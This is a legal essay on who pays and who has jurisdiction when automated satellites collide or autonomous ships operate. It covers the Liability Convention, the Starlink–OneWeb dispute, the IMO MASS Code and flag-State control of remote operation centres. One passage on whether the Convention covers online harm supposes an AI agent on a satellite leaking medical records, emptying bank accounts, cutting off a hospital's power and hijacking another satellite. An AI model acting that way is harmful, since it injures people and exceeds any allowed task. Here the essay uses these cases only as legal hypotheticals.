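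No claim followed the first accidental high-speed collision between two intact satellites, which NASA's *Consequences of the Collision of Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251* (2009) places at an altitude of 790 kilometres. On 10 February 2009, over Siberia, the Russian satellite Cosmos 2251 destroyed Iridium 33, which an American company was using for mobile telephony. Iridium had a spare satellite ready, and Russia had lost only a satellite that had been dead since about 1995.

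A claim would also have been hard to prove. The Space Review's *Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251 three years later* recounts the arguments. Russia said its satellite could not manoeuvre and blamed Iridium for failing to move. Iridium replied that it had no obligation to avoid a collision, even if it had known one was coming. Russia had no obligation to dispose of its dead satellite either.

Von der Dunk found that, under an ordinary definition of fault, if anyone was at fault it was Iridium, because only Iridium could have moved its satellite. He thought this result unsatisfactory, since the satellite was working and in its proper orbit. Iridium also had little reason to act on the public forecast, which predicted that the satellites would miss each other by 584 metres, with a margin of error of several kilometres.

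The Convention may not have applied to the collision. Iridium 33 was launched on a Russian rocket from Baikonur in Kazakhstan, so Russia and Kazakhstan were both launching States. The United States was arguably not one, since a private company had bought the launch. The fault rule covers damage by one launching State's object to another's, but Russia was a launching State of both satellites. Von der Dunk concludes that this ruled out a claim. Commercial satellites often fly on foreign rockets, so the same problem could defeat later claims.

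The most recent of these cases began in March 2021, when mission controllers in Houston released a 2.6-tonne pallet of used batteries from the International Space Station. NASA said the pallet would burn up harmlessly. But on 8 March 2024 a 1.6-pound (0.7-kilogram) metal support survived re-entry and went through the roof and upper floor of Alejandro Otero's house in Naples, Florida, while his son was in the next room. The US military had predicted re-entry over the Gulf of Mexico. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit adviser to the US government, told NPR that Naples was directly downrange (Michigan Public, 2024).

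The family's lawyer describes what followed in *A Defense Attorney's Guide to the Galaxy* (Worthy, 2025). The Convention gives individuals no right to sue, and it also excludes a launching State's own nationals. The Oteros therefore filed a claim with NASA in May 2024 under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people seek compensation from the US government. They asked for more than $80,000 for uninsured losses, interrupted business, mental anguish and other costs, according to Insurance Journal (2024).

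Worthy argued that NASA should accept strict liability, as the United States must toward foreign victims, or alternatively that the accident itself was evidence of negligence. The first argument was difficult because the Supreme Court held in 1972 that the Act does not allow strict liability. NASA offered to settle in November 2024 and paid $44,151.22 in total to the family and their home insurer. If the same piece had hit a house in Canada, the Canadian government could have claimed compensation without proving negligence.

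An American whose house was hit by part of a US-launched AI satellite would also have to rely on domestic law, usually by suing the private operator.

### When two automated satellites collide

Suppose an American satellite and a Japanese one, each launched from its own country, are on course to collide. Each carries software that chooses and carries out avoidance manoeuvres. Each program treats the other satellite's course as fixed and raises its own satellite's orbit by one kilometre. The satellites collide a kilometre higher and destroy each other. Either manoeuvre alone would have prevented the collision.

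Both governments could claim, and both would have to prove fault. Von der Dunk starts with a legal dictionary's definition of fault: an error of judgment or conduct, or an intentional or negligent failure to maintain some standard of conduct. He infers that a party can be at fault only if it had a choice and knew enough to see that it should act. However, the Convention contains no standard of care to compare the conduct with, a problem that Li and several earlier scholars have raised.

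The Convention refers to the fault of a state and of persons, and a program is neither. A commission would therefore have to ask what people did before the software acted. The American operator may have installed the software without testing it against other automated systems, or failed to share its planned manoeuvres. The developer may have designed the software to assume that other satellites stay on course. The US government may have licensed the satellite without asking about any of this, which could itself be a fault.

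A claimant's most promising approach is to show that the operator was at fault. Under the Outer Space Treaty, the United States is responsible for its companies' activities in space, so an American operator's negligence should count against the United States. This weakens Li's suggestion that a launching State could escape liability by arguing that an autonomous system caused the accident by itself, since somebody chose the system and decided how much to leave to it.

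Li's concern is more justified if the developer is foreign. Suppose a German company made the error and the American operator had tested the software competently. The United States could argue that it is not responsible for the German company. Germany did not launch the satellite, so the Convention does not make it liable, and Japan might recover nothing. The same could happen if the American operator had sold the satellite to a company from a state that took no part in the launch.

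In this example, the most likely basis for finding fault is the assumption that the other satellite will hold its course. That was reasonable when few satellites could avoid collisions by themselves, but it is hard to defend now that operators have thousands of such satellites in orbit.

Both operators made the same mistake, so a commission would probably divide the loss. The Convention's rule for dividing a loss covers only cases where the victim is a third state. The two states then share the cost according to their fault, or equally if nobody can establish each state's share of the fault. The Space Review compares the fault standard to maritime law, which divides losses in a similar way.

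Equal fault can be expensive for the country with the cheaper satellite. If the American satellite was worth $50 million and the Japanese one $10 million, the total loss is $60 million, and each side should bear $30 million. Japan's side has lost only $10 million, so Japan would pay the United States $20 million.

Suppose fragments later hit a Brazilian satellite. Brazil could claim its whole loss from either government if it proved that one of them was at fault for the original collision. Von der Dunk explains that it would not matter which satellite the fragments came from. If a fragment fell on a house in Brazil instead, Brazil would not have to prove fault.

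Investigators can hardly examine wreckage in orbit, so most of the evidence would have to come from records on the ground:

- the collision warnings that each operator received, with the predicted distance and its margin of error
- the orbit forecasts and planned manoeuvres that each operator shared
- the software version, its settings, and whatever log of its decisions the satellite had sent down
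- emails and calls between the operators
- tracking data from somebody independent of both.

An engineer could feed the recorded warnings into a copy of the software and see whether it chooses the same manoeuvre. Rerunning it with different settings would then show whether a more careful operator could have prevented the collision. This works only if the operator has kept the old version and hands it over, and the Convention gives a Claims Commission no express power to demand it.

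The claimant might only have to show that the operator knew, or should have known, that the machine-learning system behaved this way, not explain how it reached its decision. Earlier near misses would be especially useful evidence.

### The Starlink and OneWeb dispute

In 2021 SpaceX and the British satellite company OneWeb disagreed publicly about a close approach, although their engineers had been in contact throughout. OneWeb-0178, launched on 25 March, was climbing past the orbit of Starlink-1546. According to OneWeb, the US military's tracking squadron first estimated that the satellites would pass about 60 metres apart on 3 April, with a 1.3% chance of collision.

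Starlink satellites avoid collisions automatically. According to another article in The Space Review, in 2021 they could already assess risks and plan manoeuvres without human input, although people supervised them. The companies disagreed about why SpaceX switched off the automatic system on Starlink-1546.

SpaceNews reports that Chris McLaughlin, OneWeb's head of government affairs, gave two accounts of why SpaceX disabled the system. He told The Verge that SpaceX did it so that OneWeb could move its satellite safely. He later told The Wall Street Journal that SpaceX had said it could do nothing to avoid a collision, and had therefore switched the system off.

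SpaceX's director of satellite policy, Goldman (2021), gave the company's account in a letter to the FCC. Starlink-1546 could manoeuvre, and its automated system was working. SpaceX offered to move the satellite manually, but both companies agreed to wait for better data. In a second call, on 2 April, OneWeb decided it could wait no longer, because its satellites needed more time to plan a manoeuvre. SpaceX turned the system off at OneWeb's request. Starlink satellites normally manoeuvred only about 12 hours before the closest approach, and only if the chance of collision was above 1 in 100,000.

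The satellites passed more than a kilometre apart. SpaceX said OneWeb had offered to retract its statements to the press. OneWeb denied this and stood by its account.

SpaceX has a stake in the dispute, but its account is more detailed and fits McLaughlin's first statement. The 1.3% estimate is harder to judge. Goldman writes that OneWeb acknowledged a known bias that understated the uncertainty in its forecasts. When two satellites are forecast to pass very close to each other, understating the uncertainty can make a collision look much more likely than it is. Outsiders would need both companies' raw data to check whether this happened here.

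On SpaceX's account, switching off its satellite's automated safety system was probably the careful thing to do. OneWeb's engineers were planning a manoeuvre around the satellite and needed it to stay on its predicted course, and an automated manoeuvre at the wrong moment could have moved it into their path. If the satellites had collided, a newspaper reader might well have blamed SpaceX for switching the system off. To decide who was at fault, a commission would have to know who had asked for what, and when.

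### Proposals for reform

Strict liability would make a launching State pay for any collision that followed a manoeuvre chosen by software, whether or not anybody was at fault. This would help a victim whose satellite had not manoeuvred, but it would not work well when both satellites had. In the example above, the United States would owe Japan $10 million and Japan would owe the United States $50 million, so each side would bear the other's loss.

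Making operators liable without fault whenever their software moves a satellite could discourage them from moving satellites at all. An operator whose satellite stayed put would pay for a collision only if it was at fault, while one whose software tried to avoid the collision would pay regardless. A milder rule would presume that the operator was at fault if its software moved the satellite, but let the operator rebut that presumption with its records, which would give operators a good reason to keep their logs.

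Li questions even the existing strict liability for damage on the ground. He argues that launching states have less control over autonomous systems, and that victims can now find out more about what went wrong. Neither argument is persuasive. The Soviet Union could not control Cosmos 954 when it fell, and the Convention still served its purpose. As for information, OneWeb and SpaceX could not agree on what they had told each other in two phone calls, and a homeowner would know far less than either company. Li also quotes Bratu, Lodder and van der Linden, who see no particular difficulty in holding states absolutely liable for autonomous objects that cause damage on Earth.

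Li would also widen the definition of a launching State, and considers it fair to hold the developer's home state liable for faulty AI. Japan could then claim from Germany in the case of the German developer. But Germany could also become liable for satellites its government knew nothing about, and many developers in different countries may have contributed to one system. Extending liability to the operator's home state would be simpler and would also cover satellites sold in orbit.

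Li also proposes a standard of care for software, which would address the main weakness of the fault rule. The standard could require operators to test their systems against other automated satellites, share planned manoeuvres, keep decision logs and have a person available to answer calls. OneWeb sought something similar in 2021 when, according to SpaceNews, it asked the FCC to require SpaceX to coordinate closely with other operators and "not rely solely on its automated system".

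The standard would have to allow for false alarms. If Iridium had moved a satellite every time the predicted miss distance fell within the forecast's margin of error of several kilometres, it would have wasted fuel on many harmless encounters. Rules on testing, communication and records should also last longer than any fixed threshold, which would become outdated as tracking improved.

Traffic rules would determine which satellite has to move. In the example, almost any rule would have prevented the collision if both programs had followed it. One operator's good practice is not enough. In 2021, Starlink took responsibility by default for moving its satellites out of the way, which works well until they encounter another company's satellites with the same default. Airliners avoid this problem because their collision-avoidance systems communicate, so that one climbs while the other descends.

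The International Institute of Space Law's *Balancing Innovation and Responsibility* (2024) draws on the Chicago Convention on civil aviation for models of traffic management. Under that convention, an international organisation sets the rules for aircraft over the high seas, but no organisation has equivalent authority over orbits. Governments would also have to decide how to treat military satellites, whose exact positions they may want to keep secret, and dead satellites can't move out of the way.

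Traffic rules would also make fault easier to prove, since a commission could start by checking which satellite had broken them. They are probably the most useful of these reforms, because they would prevent some collisions and help decide who pays for others.

Insurance can make sure that money is available, but it does not determine who should pay. US law requires companies with a launch or re-entry licence to carry liability insurance for third-party claims, or show that they can pay them, up to $500 million. Worthy explains that the US government covers claims above the required amount, up to roughly $3 billion. These rules are for launch and re-entry, so they may not apply to a collision between two satellites years after launch. In 2009 von der Dunk found that US law on satellite radio licences did not require operators to cover international liability claims.

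Liability insurance pays only if the insured party is liable. If nobody can prove fault, the owner of a destroyed satellite needs its own insurance. Likewise, the Oteros' home insurer paid for their repairs before NASA had agreed to pay anything. The International Institute of Space Law's working group also considered adapting the liability and insurance models of air and maritime law. One maritime model, a convention on hazardous cargo, combines strict liability up to a limit with compulsory insurance and a fund for larger losses.

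Amending the Liability Convention would be slow. An amendment takes effect only once a majority of the parties have accepted it, and it binds only those that accept it. But the Convention allows states to make additional agreements among themselves, so the few governments whose companies run most automated satellites could agree on traffic rules and a standard of care without waiting for everyone else.

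### Does the Convention cover online harm?

An AI agent running on a satellite is more likely to harm people through what it does online than by causing a collision. The Convention defines damage only as death, injury or other harm to health, and lost or damaged property. An agent that publishes a false accusation or leaks medical records normally causes none of these, so the Convention probably doesn't cover most losses of this kind.

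Theft is a closer case, because an agent that empties a bank account arguably causes a loss of property. The claimant would still have to show that the space object caused the loss. One could argue for a broad reading because the Convention does not mention physical impact and a "space object" includes its component parts, such as the computer running the agent. But Li reports that scholars disagree about whether the Convention covers even the indirect consequences of ordinary accidents.

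The broad reading would also have extreme results. Victims on the ground do not have to prove fault, and the Convention sets no upper limit on compensation. If a customer used a satellite's computers for fraud, every launching State, even one that had only provided the launch site, could owe the victims their entire losses. The same fraud from a data centre on land would create no such liability. States probably did not mean to accept this in a treaty about falling debris and collisions.

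A claim would be more plausible if the agent's messages led to physical harm, such as a patient dying after the messages cut off a hospital's power. Death is clearly damage under the Convention, so the dispute would be about whether the satellite caused it.

An agent running on one satellite could also take control of another company's satellite and steer it into a third. The launching State of the hijacked satellite could argue that neither it nor the operator was at fault, unless the operator had neglected security. The victim's government would then have to argue that the agent's satellite caused the damage, even though that satellite hit nothing.

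For ordinary online losses, victims would normally have to sue the operator in a national court.

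## Who is responsible for a ship steered by software on the high seas?

On the high seas, a ship steered by software is subject to its flag State, like a fully crewed ship. The flag State must ensure that a qualified master is in charge. Since July 2026, an international code has recommended that this master be a human, who may work from an office ashore. Neither the law of the sea nor the code determines who pays for an accident.

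Most safety rules for ships come from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping. Few ships sail without a crew or under remote control so far, but a growing number have done so successfully in trials, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). Japan's trials, for example, use four ships and two remote operations centres, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). A remote operations centre is a place, usually ashore, from which people supervise or steer an autonomous ship.

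### What the flag State must do

Article 91 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea lets each state set its own conditions for registering ships but requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag state, a term the Convention does not define. Article 92 allows a ship only one flag at a time and gives the flag state exclusive jurisdiction over it on the high seas, apart from exceptions in treaties. For example, a foreign warship may board a ship it suspects of piracy, but it may not board one to check whether the navigation software is safe. The same rules generally apply in the exclusive economic zones of other states.

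Article 94 requires the flag State to "effectively exercise its jurisdiction and control" over the ship in administrative, technical and social matters. The State must keep a register of ships and apply its national law to the ship's master, officers and crew. A qualified surveyor must inspect the ship before registration and at intervals afterwards. If the ship is involved in a serious accident on the high seas, the flag State must hold an inquiry.

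Article 94 also requires each ship to be in the charge of a master and officers with suitable qualifications, but it does not say they must be on board. The crew must be "appropriate in qualification and numbers" for the type of ship and its equipment, and for a ship designed to sail with nobody aboard, the appropriate number on board might be zero. Leite Neves da Luz, in *The IMO MASS Code, Flag-State Duties and the Architecture of Control*, argues that Article 94 is concerned with whether control is qualified and effective, and does not make legal command depend on being on the bridge. It would be much harder to argue that a ship needs no master at all. An AI agent cannot hold a seafarer's certificate, so a flag State that let one navigate a ship with no human in charge would probably breach Article 94.

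Article 98 requires the flag State to make its masters help anyone they find in danger at sea, unless this would seriously endanger their own ship or the people on it. Masters who learn of people in distress must go to their rescue as fast as possible, so far as this can reasonably be expected of them. After a collision, they must help the other ship and the people aboard.

All of this assumes that a vessel without a crew is still a ship. The Convention does not define "ship", but *Exercising Flag State Jurisdiction over Land-Based Remote Operation Centres* (Halog and Margat, 2025) reports that most authors accept autonomous vessels as ships.

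### The Saiga judgment

In October 1997, Guinean patrol boats arrested the Saiga, a tanker flying the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines that had been selling fuel to fishing boats off West Africa. Saint Vincent took the case to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea. Guinea argued that there was no genuine link between Saint Vincent and the ship, and that Saint Vincent could not claim for people who were not its nationals. The tribunal rejected both arguments in its 1999 judgment, known as Saiga No. 2.

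The tribunal held that the genuine link is meant to make flag States carry out their duties more effectively, not to give other states a test for challenging a ship's registration. The ruling protects even lax registers. If an autonomous ship's owner, software developer and supervisors are all outside the flag State, other governments must still treat the ship as having that state's nationality. Under Article 94, a government that sees clear signs of poor control may report them to the flag State, which must then investigate.

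The tribunal treated the ship, everything on it and "every person involved or interested in its operations" as a unit, so Saint Vincent could claim for all of them, whatever their nationality. It applied the same principle in 2014 to the Virginia G, a Panamanian tanker that Guinea-Bissau had arrested.

Read literally, those words include somebody who steers the ship from an office. But the tribunal was deciding for whom a flag State may seek compensation, not whom it may inspect or punish. A right to protect somebody abroad does not include a right to send inspectors there.

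### What the MASS Code recommends

On 22 May 2026, IMO's Maritime Safety Committee adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) in resolution MSC.595(111). The Code took effect on 1 July but is not mandatory. It defines a maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) as one that can operate, to a varying degree, independently of human interaction. The technology must supplement or replace work that the crew on board would otherwise do, so ordinary automation isn't enough. The Code applies to individual functions, so a cargo ship with engineers aboard and an AI agent navigating could fall under it.

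The Code's own definition of an "agent" covers both humans and software that carry out or supervise control actions. The master, however, should be human in every mode of operation. Leite Neves da Luz sets out the main provisions on command:

- The master is responsible for safe operation at all times and must have the means to intervene.
- The master may work from a remote operations centre, but should be on the ship if crew or other people are aboard.
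- Several masters may take turns during a voyage, with only one responsible at any moment.
- A new master must have enough time to understand the ship's situation before taking over.
- The override for autonomous navigation should be simple, immediately available and independent of the system it overrides.

Under other provisions, the software should be auditable and traceable to the companies that developed, deployed or operate it, and the staff should understand how it works. Systems should log their performance, failures and automated decisions, and keep the data for at least 30 days for governments and accident investigators. A software update that could affect the stability or security of a system calls for another survey of the ship. If conditions go beyond what the ship can handle safely, it should enter a fallback state that its designers have defined and tested.

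*A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Friedman, 2026), which is based on an advanced draft of the code, argues that calling a function autonomous contradicts requiring humans to oversee it. In practice the two can coexist, because software can choose every turn while a person watches and keeps the power to stop it. The paper also describes the draft as unclear about whether software could replace the people in a remote operations centre. The adopted text defines a remote operator as "a qualified person". Software ashore could still do much of the work, but it could not be the remote operator or the master.

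The harder problem is whether the human can intervene in practice. Two ships approaching each other at a combined speed of 30 knots close one nautical mile every two minutes. If the software alerts a master ashore when they are two nautical miles apart, the master has four minutes to understand the situation, decide, and turn a ship that responds slowly. A delayed signal or an alert from another ship would leave less time. Leite Neves da Luz calls this a capability gap, in which a person has responsibility but lacks the information, time, authority or means to exercise it.

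A flag State can make the Code binding on its own ships by writing it into national law or into its conditions for registration. Leite Neves da Luz argues that until governments widely accept the Code, it is not one of the "generally accepted" international rules that Article 94 obliges flag States to follow. It may still influence what courts and regulators consider reasonable, and an operator whose override failed would struggle to justify ignoring the only international standard on the subject.

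### Liability, rescue and pollution

Hill Dickinson's *IMO adopts international safety code for autonomous shipping* (2026), a law firm's analysis, confirms that the Code does not allocate liability. Existing liability conventions assume that a master and crew are on board. The firm expects claims to extend beyond shipowners and charterers to the companies that run remote operations centres or develop the software. These businesses can divide the risks among themselves by contract, but other people who suffer losses, such as a fisherman whose boat is sunk by a ship, have no contract with any of them.

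At the May session, one government wanted the Code's preamble to emphasise liability, including possible strict liability for more autonomous ships, but the adopted preamble does not mention liability. Existing law therefore continues to apply, and its rules depend on the kind of damage. The 1992 convention on oil pollution from tankers makes the registered owner liable without proof of fault, so it generally doesn't matter whether a person or a program ran the ship aground. Under the 1910 convention on collisions, a shipowner pays only if its ship was at fault, so a claimant would have to look for human mistakes behind the software's decision, much as after a collision between two automated satellites.

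The logs would be the main evidence, and 30 days is a short time to keep them. The owner of a missing fishing boat might need longer to identify the ship that hit it. An operator that knows of an accident should keep the data, but the software may not have detected hitting a small wooden boat.

The Code's chapter on rescue calls for a plan for each ship and for rescue equipment that works without a crew. According to Hill Dickinson, the International Maritime Rescue Federation objects that the chapter does not specify how a crewless ship would get people out of the water or where it would put them. Such ships may carry sensors that detect a person in the water better than a lookout can. A remote master could at least send the ship to the spot, pass on its position and keep watch until help arrived. Article 98 requires only what is reasonable, which should excuse a master caught in a storm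 but not an owner who ordered a ship without any means of rescue.

Friedman also suggests that a spill caused by software might not count as pollution under the Convention on the Law of the Sea, which defines pollution as something introduced into the sea "by man". This seems unlikely, because the definition covers indirect as well as direct introduction, and a company that sends out a ship full of oil has at least indirectly introduced what leaks from it. Her concern about coastal waters is stronger. An autonomous ship's sensors may collect information that the coastal state considers sensitive, and the state could then argue that the ship has lost its right of innocent passage. The Code mostly addresses risks to the ship's systems, with little on the risks that those systems create for others.

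### The road to a mandatory code

IMO plans a trial period, the "experience-building phase", in which governments and companies report how the Code works in practice. It expects to begin writing a mandatory version in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. The mandatory version would take effect through a new chapter in the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea, the main treaty on ship safety.

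Several delegations at the May session considered these dates unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group kept 2030 as the target for adoption but accepted that it might have to revisit that date. DNV, one of the private classification societies that inspect ships for owners and governments, adds in *IMO MSC 111* (2026) that IMO may adopt the mandatory code before the trial period has ended. That would make the timetable easier to keep, but governments could then adopt binding rules before they have seen much evidence.

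The working group did not have time to design the trial period in May, so the committee left that to its next session. IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026) gives the dates as 14 to 18 December 2026. As of early December, the committee has made no further decisions. It plans to work on a framework for the trial period, a standard reporting form, a shared data store and precise requests to IMO's technical bodies.

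The design of the reporting form matters because little can be learned from counting voyages without accidents. Leite Neves da Luz recommends studying near misses, failed attempts to override the software, poor connections, and software updates that change which tasks are done by people and which by machines. Companies have little reason to report such events voluntarily, so the form will have to include specific questions about them.

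### A ship under one flag, run from another country

Suppose an AI agent steers a Liberian-flagged cargo ship while a Filipino master supervises from a remote operations centre in Norway. In the middle of the Atlantic, the ship hits a Ghanaian fishing boat and kills two of the boat's crew. As the flag State, Liberia must hold an inquiry, but the master, the screens and probably the logs are in Norway.

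Liberia and Norway can each make rules for what happens at the centre, Norway because the centre is on its territory and Liberia because it has authority over the ship. Under the Lotus rule on enforcement, only Norway may enforce anything there without the other's consent. The table shows how authority would be divided after the collision.

| Action | Liberia (flag State) | Norway (state where the centre is) |
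|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the ship's certificates | Yes | No |
| Board the ship on the high seas | Yes | Only with Liberia's consent |
| Search the centre and seize its logs | Only with Norway's consent | Yes, under its own law |
| Prosecute the master | Yes, if it can obtain custody | Doubtful |

Norway's power to prosecute is doubtful because Article 97, which reversed the outcome of the Lotus case, leaves prosecution to the flag state and the accused person's own state. The article covers the master "or any other person in the service of the ship". If those words include a master in an office, only Liberia and the Philippines could bring charges, even though the master is in Norway and any negligence took place there. A Norwegian prosecutor would answer that the article was written for people at sea, although its wording contains no such limit.

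The 30-day minimum for keeping data is also too short, because one government's formal request to another for evidence can easily take longer than a month. Liberia would do better to require shipowners to send it copies of the logs automatically as a condition of registration.

### Can the flag State control a foreign centre?

Halog and Margat, of the German Aerospace Center, argue that the flag State cannot control such a centre effectively. They make three arguments, any one of which would be enough:

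1. The flag-State rules are in Part VII of the Convention, which Article 86 confines to the sea. They do not apply to an office on land.
2. Even if they did, they cover ships and crews. A centre cannot move over water, so it is not a ship, and its staff do not serve on a seagoing ship, so they are not crew.
3. Even if the centre and its staff were covered, the flag State could not enforce its rules in another state's territory. Its control would depend on that state's cooperation and would therefore not be effective, as Article 94 requires.

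They conclude that, under the present law, a flag State may not register an autonomous ship whose remote operations centre is in another country.

Most of the writers they discuss disagree with them on the first two points. Ringbom, Parlov, and Min and Choi apply Article 94 directly to foreign centres. Ringbom and Parlov also treat the centre's staff as crew, because the staff do the crew's work. Yoo and Shan go further and regard the ship and the centre as one "comprehensive system".

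The argument from Article 86 is the weakest. Flag States perform many of their Article 94 duties on land, such as keeping a register, setting training standards and holding inquiries, so Article 86 is more naturally read as describing where the ship is than where everyone connected with it must be. In any case, a flag State would not need the Convention's permission to regulate the centre, because steering the State's ships gives the centre a genuine connection to it.

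Whether the staff are crew is harder to decide. Halog and Margat concede that the ordinary meaning of "crew" is broad enough to include them, but argue that the Convention's maritime context narrows it. The MASS Code gives some support to the opposing view, because it permits a flag State to designate a centre as a location directly associated with the ship's bridge, so that training and watchkeeping standards can apply there. One delegation objected in May that nobody yet had enough experience to make that judgment. A non-mandatory code cannot change what "crew" means in a treaty, but if many flag States use this option, their practice could influence how courts interpret the word.

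The argument about enforcement is much stronger, and many of the same authors accept its premise. Parlov writes that the flag State will not always be able to exercise effective control unless the centre is on its territory or it has an agreement with the state where the centre is. Ringbom thinks another state will almost inevitably have to perform some of the flag State's duties. Halog and Margat cite Yurika's example of attackers who break into a centre. The flag State could not send anyone in to stop them, and the local police would act under local law.

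However, Halog and Margat compare the foreign centre with an unusually well-supervised conventional ship. They assume that a conventional ship can normally return to its flag State for inspection, but many ships under the large open registries never call at a port there. Surveyors from classification societies inspect them abroad on the flag State's behalf, and foreign port authorities detain the unsafe ones. If dependence on others made control ineffective, much of the world's fleet would already be in breach of Article 94.

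The flag State also has power over the ship. Under the MASS Code, a remote operations centre needs a separate certificate for each ship it operates, issued by that ship's flag State or an organisation acting for it. If the flag State withdraws the centre's certificate, it should also review the ship's own certificates. An owner whose ship loses its certificates will have trouble insuring it or entering ports. Halog and Margat point out that withdrawing a certificate still depends on port authorities and does not give immediate access to the centre, which could be decisive in an emergency. For routine supervision, the threat of losing the ship's certificates is probably enough to make most companies let the flag State into the centre.

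Governments are divided too. The Comité Maritime International, an association of maritime lawyers, surveyed 12 states that account for a significant share of world tonnage and reported the results in 2025. Some saw no legal or practical obstacle to a centre outside the flag State. Others mentioned problems of definition, conflicting laws and enforcement, and one doubted that the flag State's control would be effective. Several delegations had raised similar doubts in IMO's Legal Committee in 2024. The survey shows no settled practice yet, so it is hard to argue that the law clearly permits or clearly forbids foreign centres.

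Even if Halog and Margat are right that registering such a ship breaches the flag State's duties, the Saiga judgment means that other states could complain but could not treat the ship as having no nationality.

### Agreements, delegated inspection and shared jurisdiction

The simplest solution would be to require every remote operations centre to be in the flag State. This would give one government power over both ship and centre. But it would prevent one centre from serving ships under several flags, and would disadvantage flag States that lack the trained staff or reliable connections to host a centre. Owners might then move their ships to the flags of the few countries that could host one.

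Several authors propose instead an agreement in which the state hosting the centre consents to inspections by the flag State. Halog and Margat object that the host could withdraw its consent. The flag State could then claim that the host had broken the agreement, but it still could not enter the centre. But every treaty has this weakness, and the flag State could suspend the ship's certificate while the dispute lasted. The number of agreements is a bigger difficulty, since ten flag States and six host states might need as many as sixty. A standard clause in the mandatory code would make these separate agreements unnecessary.

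Under another proposal, the host state or a private body would inspect the centre on the flag State's behalf. IMO's safety management rules already allow another government or a recognised organisation to certify a shipping company for the flag State, wherever the company is, and the Legal Committee has generally supported using this as a model for remote operations centres. Halog and Margat point out that a shipping company's office normally does not steer the ship, whereas a remote operations centre may. An annual audit of paperwork would give the flag State little control over the people who are navigating.

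They also fear that the host state would become the real supervisor and that the link to the flag State would be, as van Hooydonk put it in 2014, "virtual to the highest degree". One state in the survey warned that flag States' duties would become "notional". The danger is greatest if the flag State delegates decisions as well as inspections. It could instead let Norwegian inspectors visit a Norwegian centre but decide for itself whether to certify the centre, which software to accept and when to order a ship to stop. It would still be answerable under Article 94 for what its delegates missed.

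Halog and Margat prefer shared jurisdiction, in which different states would hold different powers over the same ship and centre. They present this as a fundamental change in the law of the sea. Aviation has a more modest precedent in Article 83 bis of the Chicago Convention, which lets the state where an aircraft is registered transfer certain safety duties to the state where its operator is based. Other parties to the article must recognise the transfer once they have notice of it. A similar provision for ships could make the state that hosts the centre legally responsible for it. The host state can already supervise the centre, but Coello notes that Article 94 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea does not require it to, because the ship does not fly its flag.

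Delegated inspection is the most practical of these proposals until the mandatory code exists, because it uses institutions that flag States already have. It should come with a written right of access and a rule on whose orders prevail in an emergency. If Liberia ordered the master to keep the ship moving and Norwegian police ordered everyone out of the building, the master would have to obey the police, and the ship's fallback state would then matter more than either government's legal position.

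The mandatory code would be the natural place for a duty on host states. Governments plan to attach the code to the Safety of Life at Sea Convention, so they could add the duty without renegotiating the Convention on the Law of the Sea. Halog and Margat's criticism would then be much weaker, because the flag state would no longer depend on the host state's goodwill.

### Should the genuine link include the power to audit software?

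In *Is the Captain a Code?*, Bouyayachen proposes that when software and remote servers make many of a ship's decisions, the genuine link between the ship and its flag State should be reinterpreted as the State's technical capacity to supervise and audit those systems. If a State could not monitor a ship's automated decisions, others should presume that it had failed to exercise effective jurisdiction. Bouyayachen also extends the *Saiga* idea of the ship as a unit to navigation data and software, and argues that no new treaty is needed.

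The proposal identifies an important problem, because a flag State that checks the master's certificate but knows nothing about the software may have examined the less important of the two. Surveyors could audit the software without explaining every calculation. They could read the developer's test results, compare the software's decisions with the logs, and simulate difficult encounters to see when the ship turns and whether the override works.

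Article 94 is a better basis for the audit requirement than the genuine link, because it already requires effective control over technical matters. Under the Saiga judgment, other States cannot use the genuine link to challenge a registration, so a flag State that failed the audit requirement would still be the flag State. Bouyayachen also relies on Article 94, and the proposal would lose little by relying on it alone.

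Bouyayachen anticipates that some flag States will say they cannot audit servers in other countries. She answers that Article 94 requires effective jurisdiction over the ship's digital systems wherever the servers are. But Liberia's duty to control its ships does not give its inspectors the power to enter a data centre in Ireland. Liberia can, however, refuse to register a ship unless the owner's contracts give its auditors access to the software, test records and logs. If the developer will not agree, the owner has to buy other software or register the ship under another flag, and a more permissive register may well accept it.

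Ordinary surveys are annual, but a developer might replace the navigation model every few weeks. The MASS Code calls for an extra survey after updates that may affect stability or security, but somebody has to decide which updates qualify, and the developer usually knows the most about them. A workable rule might require the developer to rerun a fixed set of tests after every update and send the results to the flag State before the new version steers a ship.

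Few flag States have staff who could judge those results. Delegations told the Maritime Safety Committee in May that many developing countries lack the technical expertise and institutions to oversee autonomous ships. Under Bouyayachen's presumption, some of these countries would fail in their duties only because they could not afford the specialists. They could hire a classification society, as they do for hull inspections, but they would still need someone who could judge the quality of its audits.

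Bouyayachen's main examples are ships that evade sanctions under obscure ownership, including the tanker Pablo, which exploded off Malaysia in 2023 and had no known insurer. Some of these ships broadcast false positions. Auditing would do little about them, because their owners deceive deliberately and a register that accepts hidden owners is unlikely to require software inspections. The proposal would work better for a company that wants to run autonomous ships lawfully and needs its flag State's certificate to do so.

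## Can a data centre at sea avoid national law?

A data centre at sea can avoid local planning rules and, if it is far enough from shore, the need for a permit from any coastal state. But its operator is still subject to the law of its home state, and usually to the laws of several other states. Nearly all the data centres now on or under the water are in port or near a coast, where the local government has authority over them. The few machines designed for the high seas are small and still at the pilot stage.

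### What is at sea now

The largest known project is off Shanghai. According to Data Center Frontier's *Innovations in Offshore Data Centers*, the Chinese company HiCloud placed sealed server modules about 35 metres under water and runs them on offshore wind power. The 24-megawatt site reached full commercial operation in May 2026. *AI’s land problem is pushing data centers into the ocean* (Kshetri, 2026) puts its cost at US$226 million.

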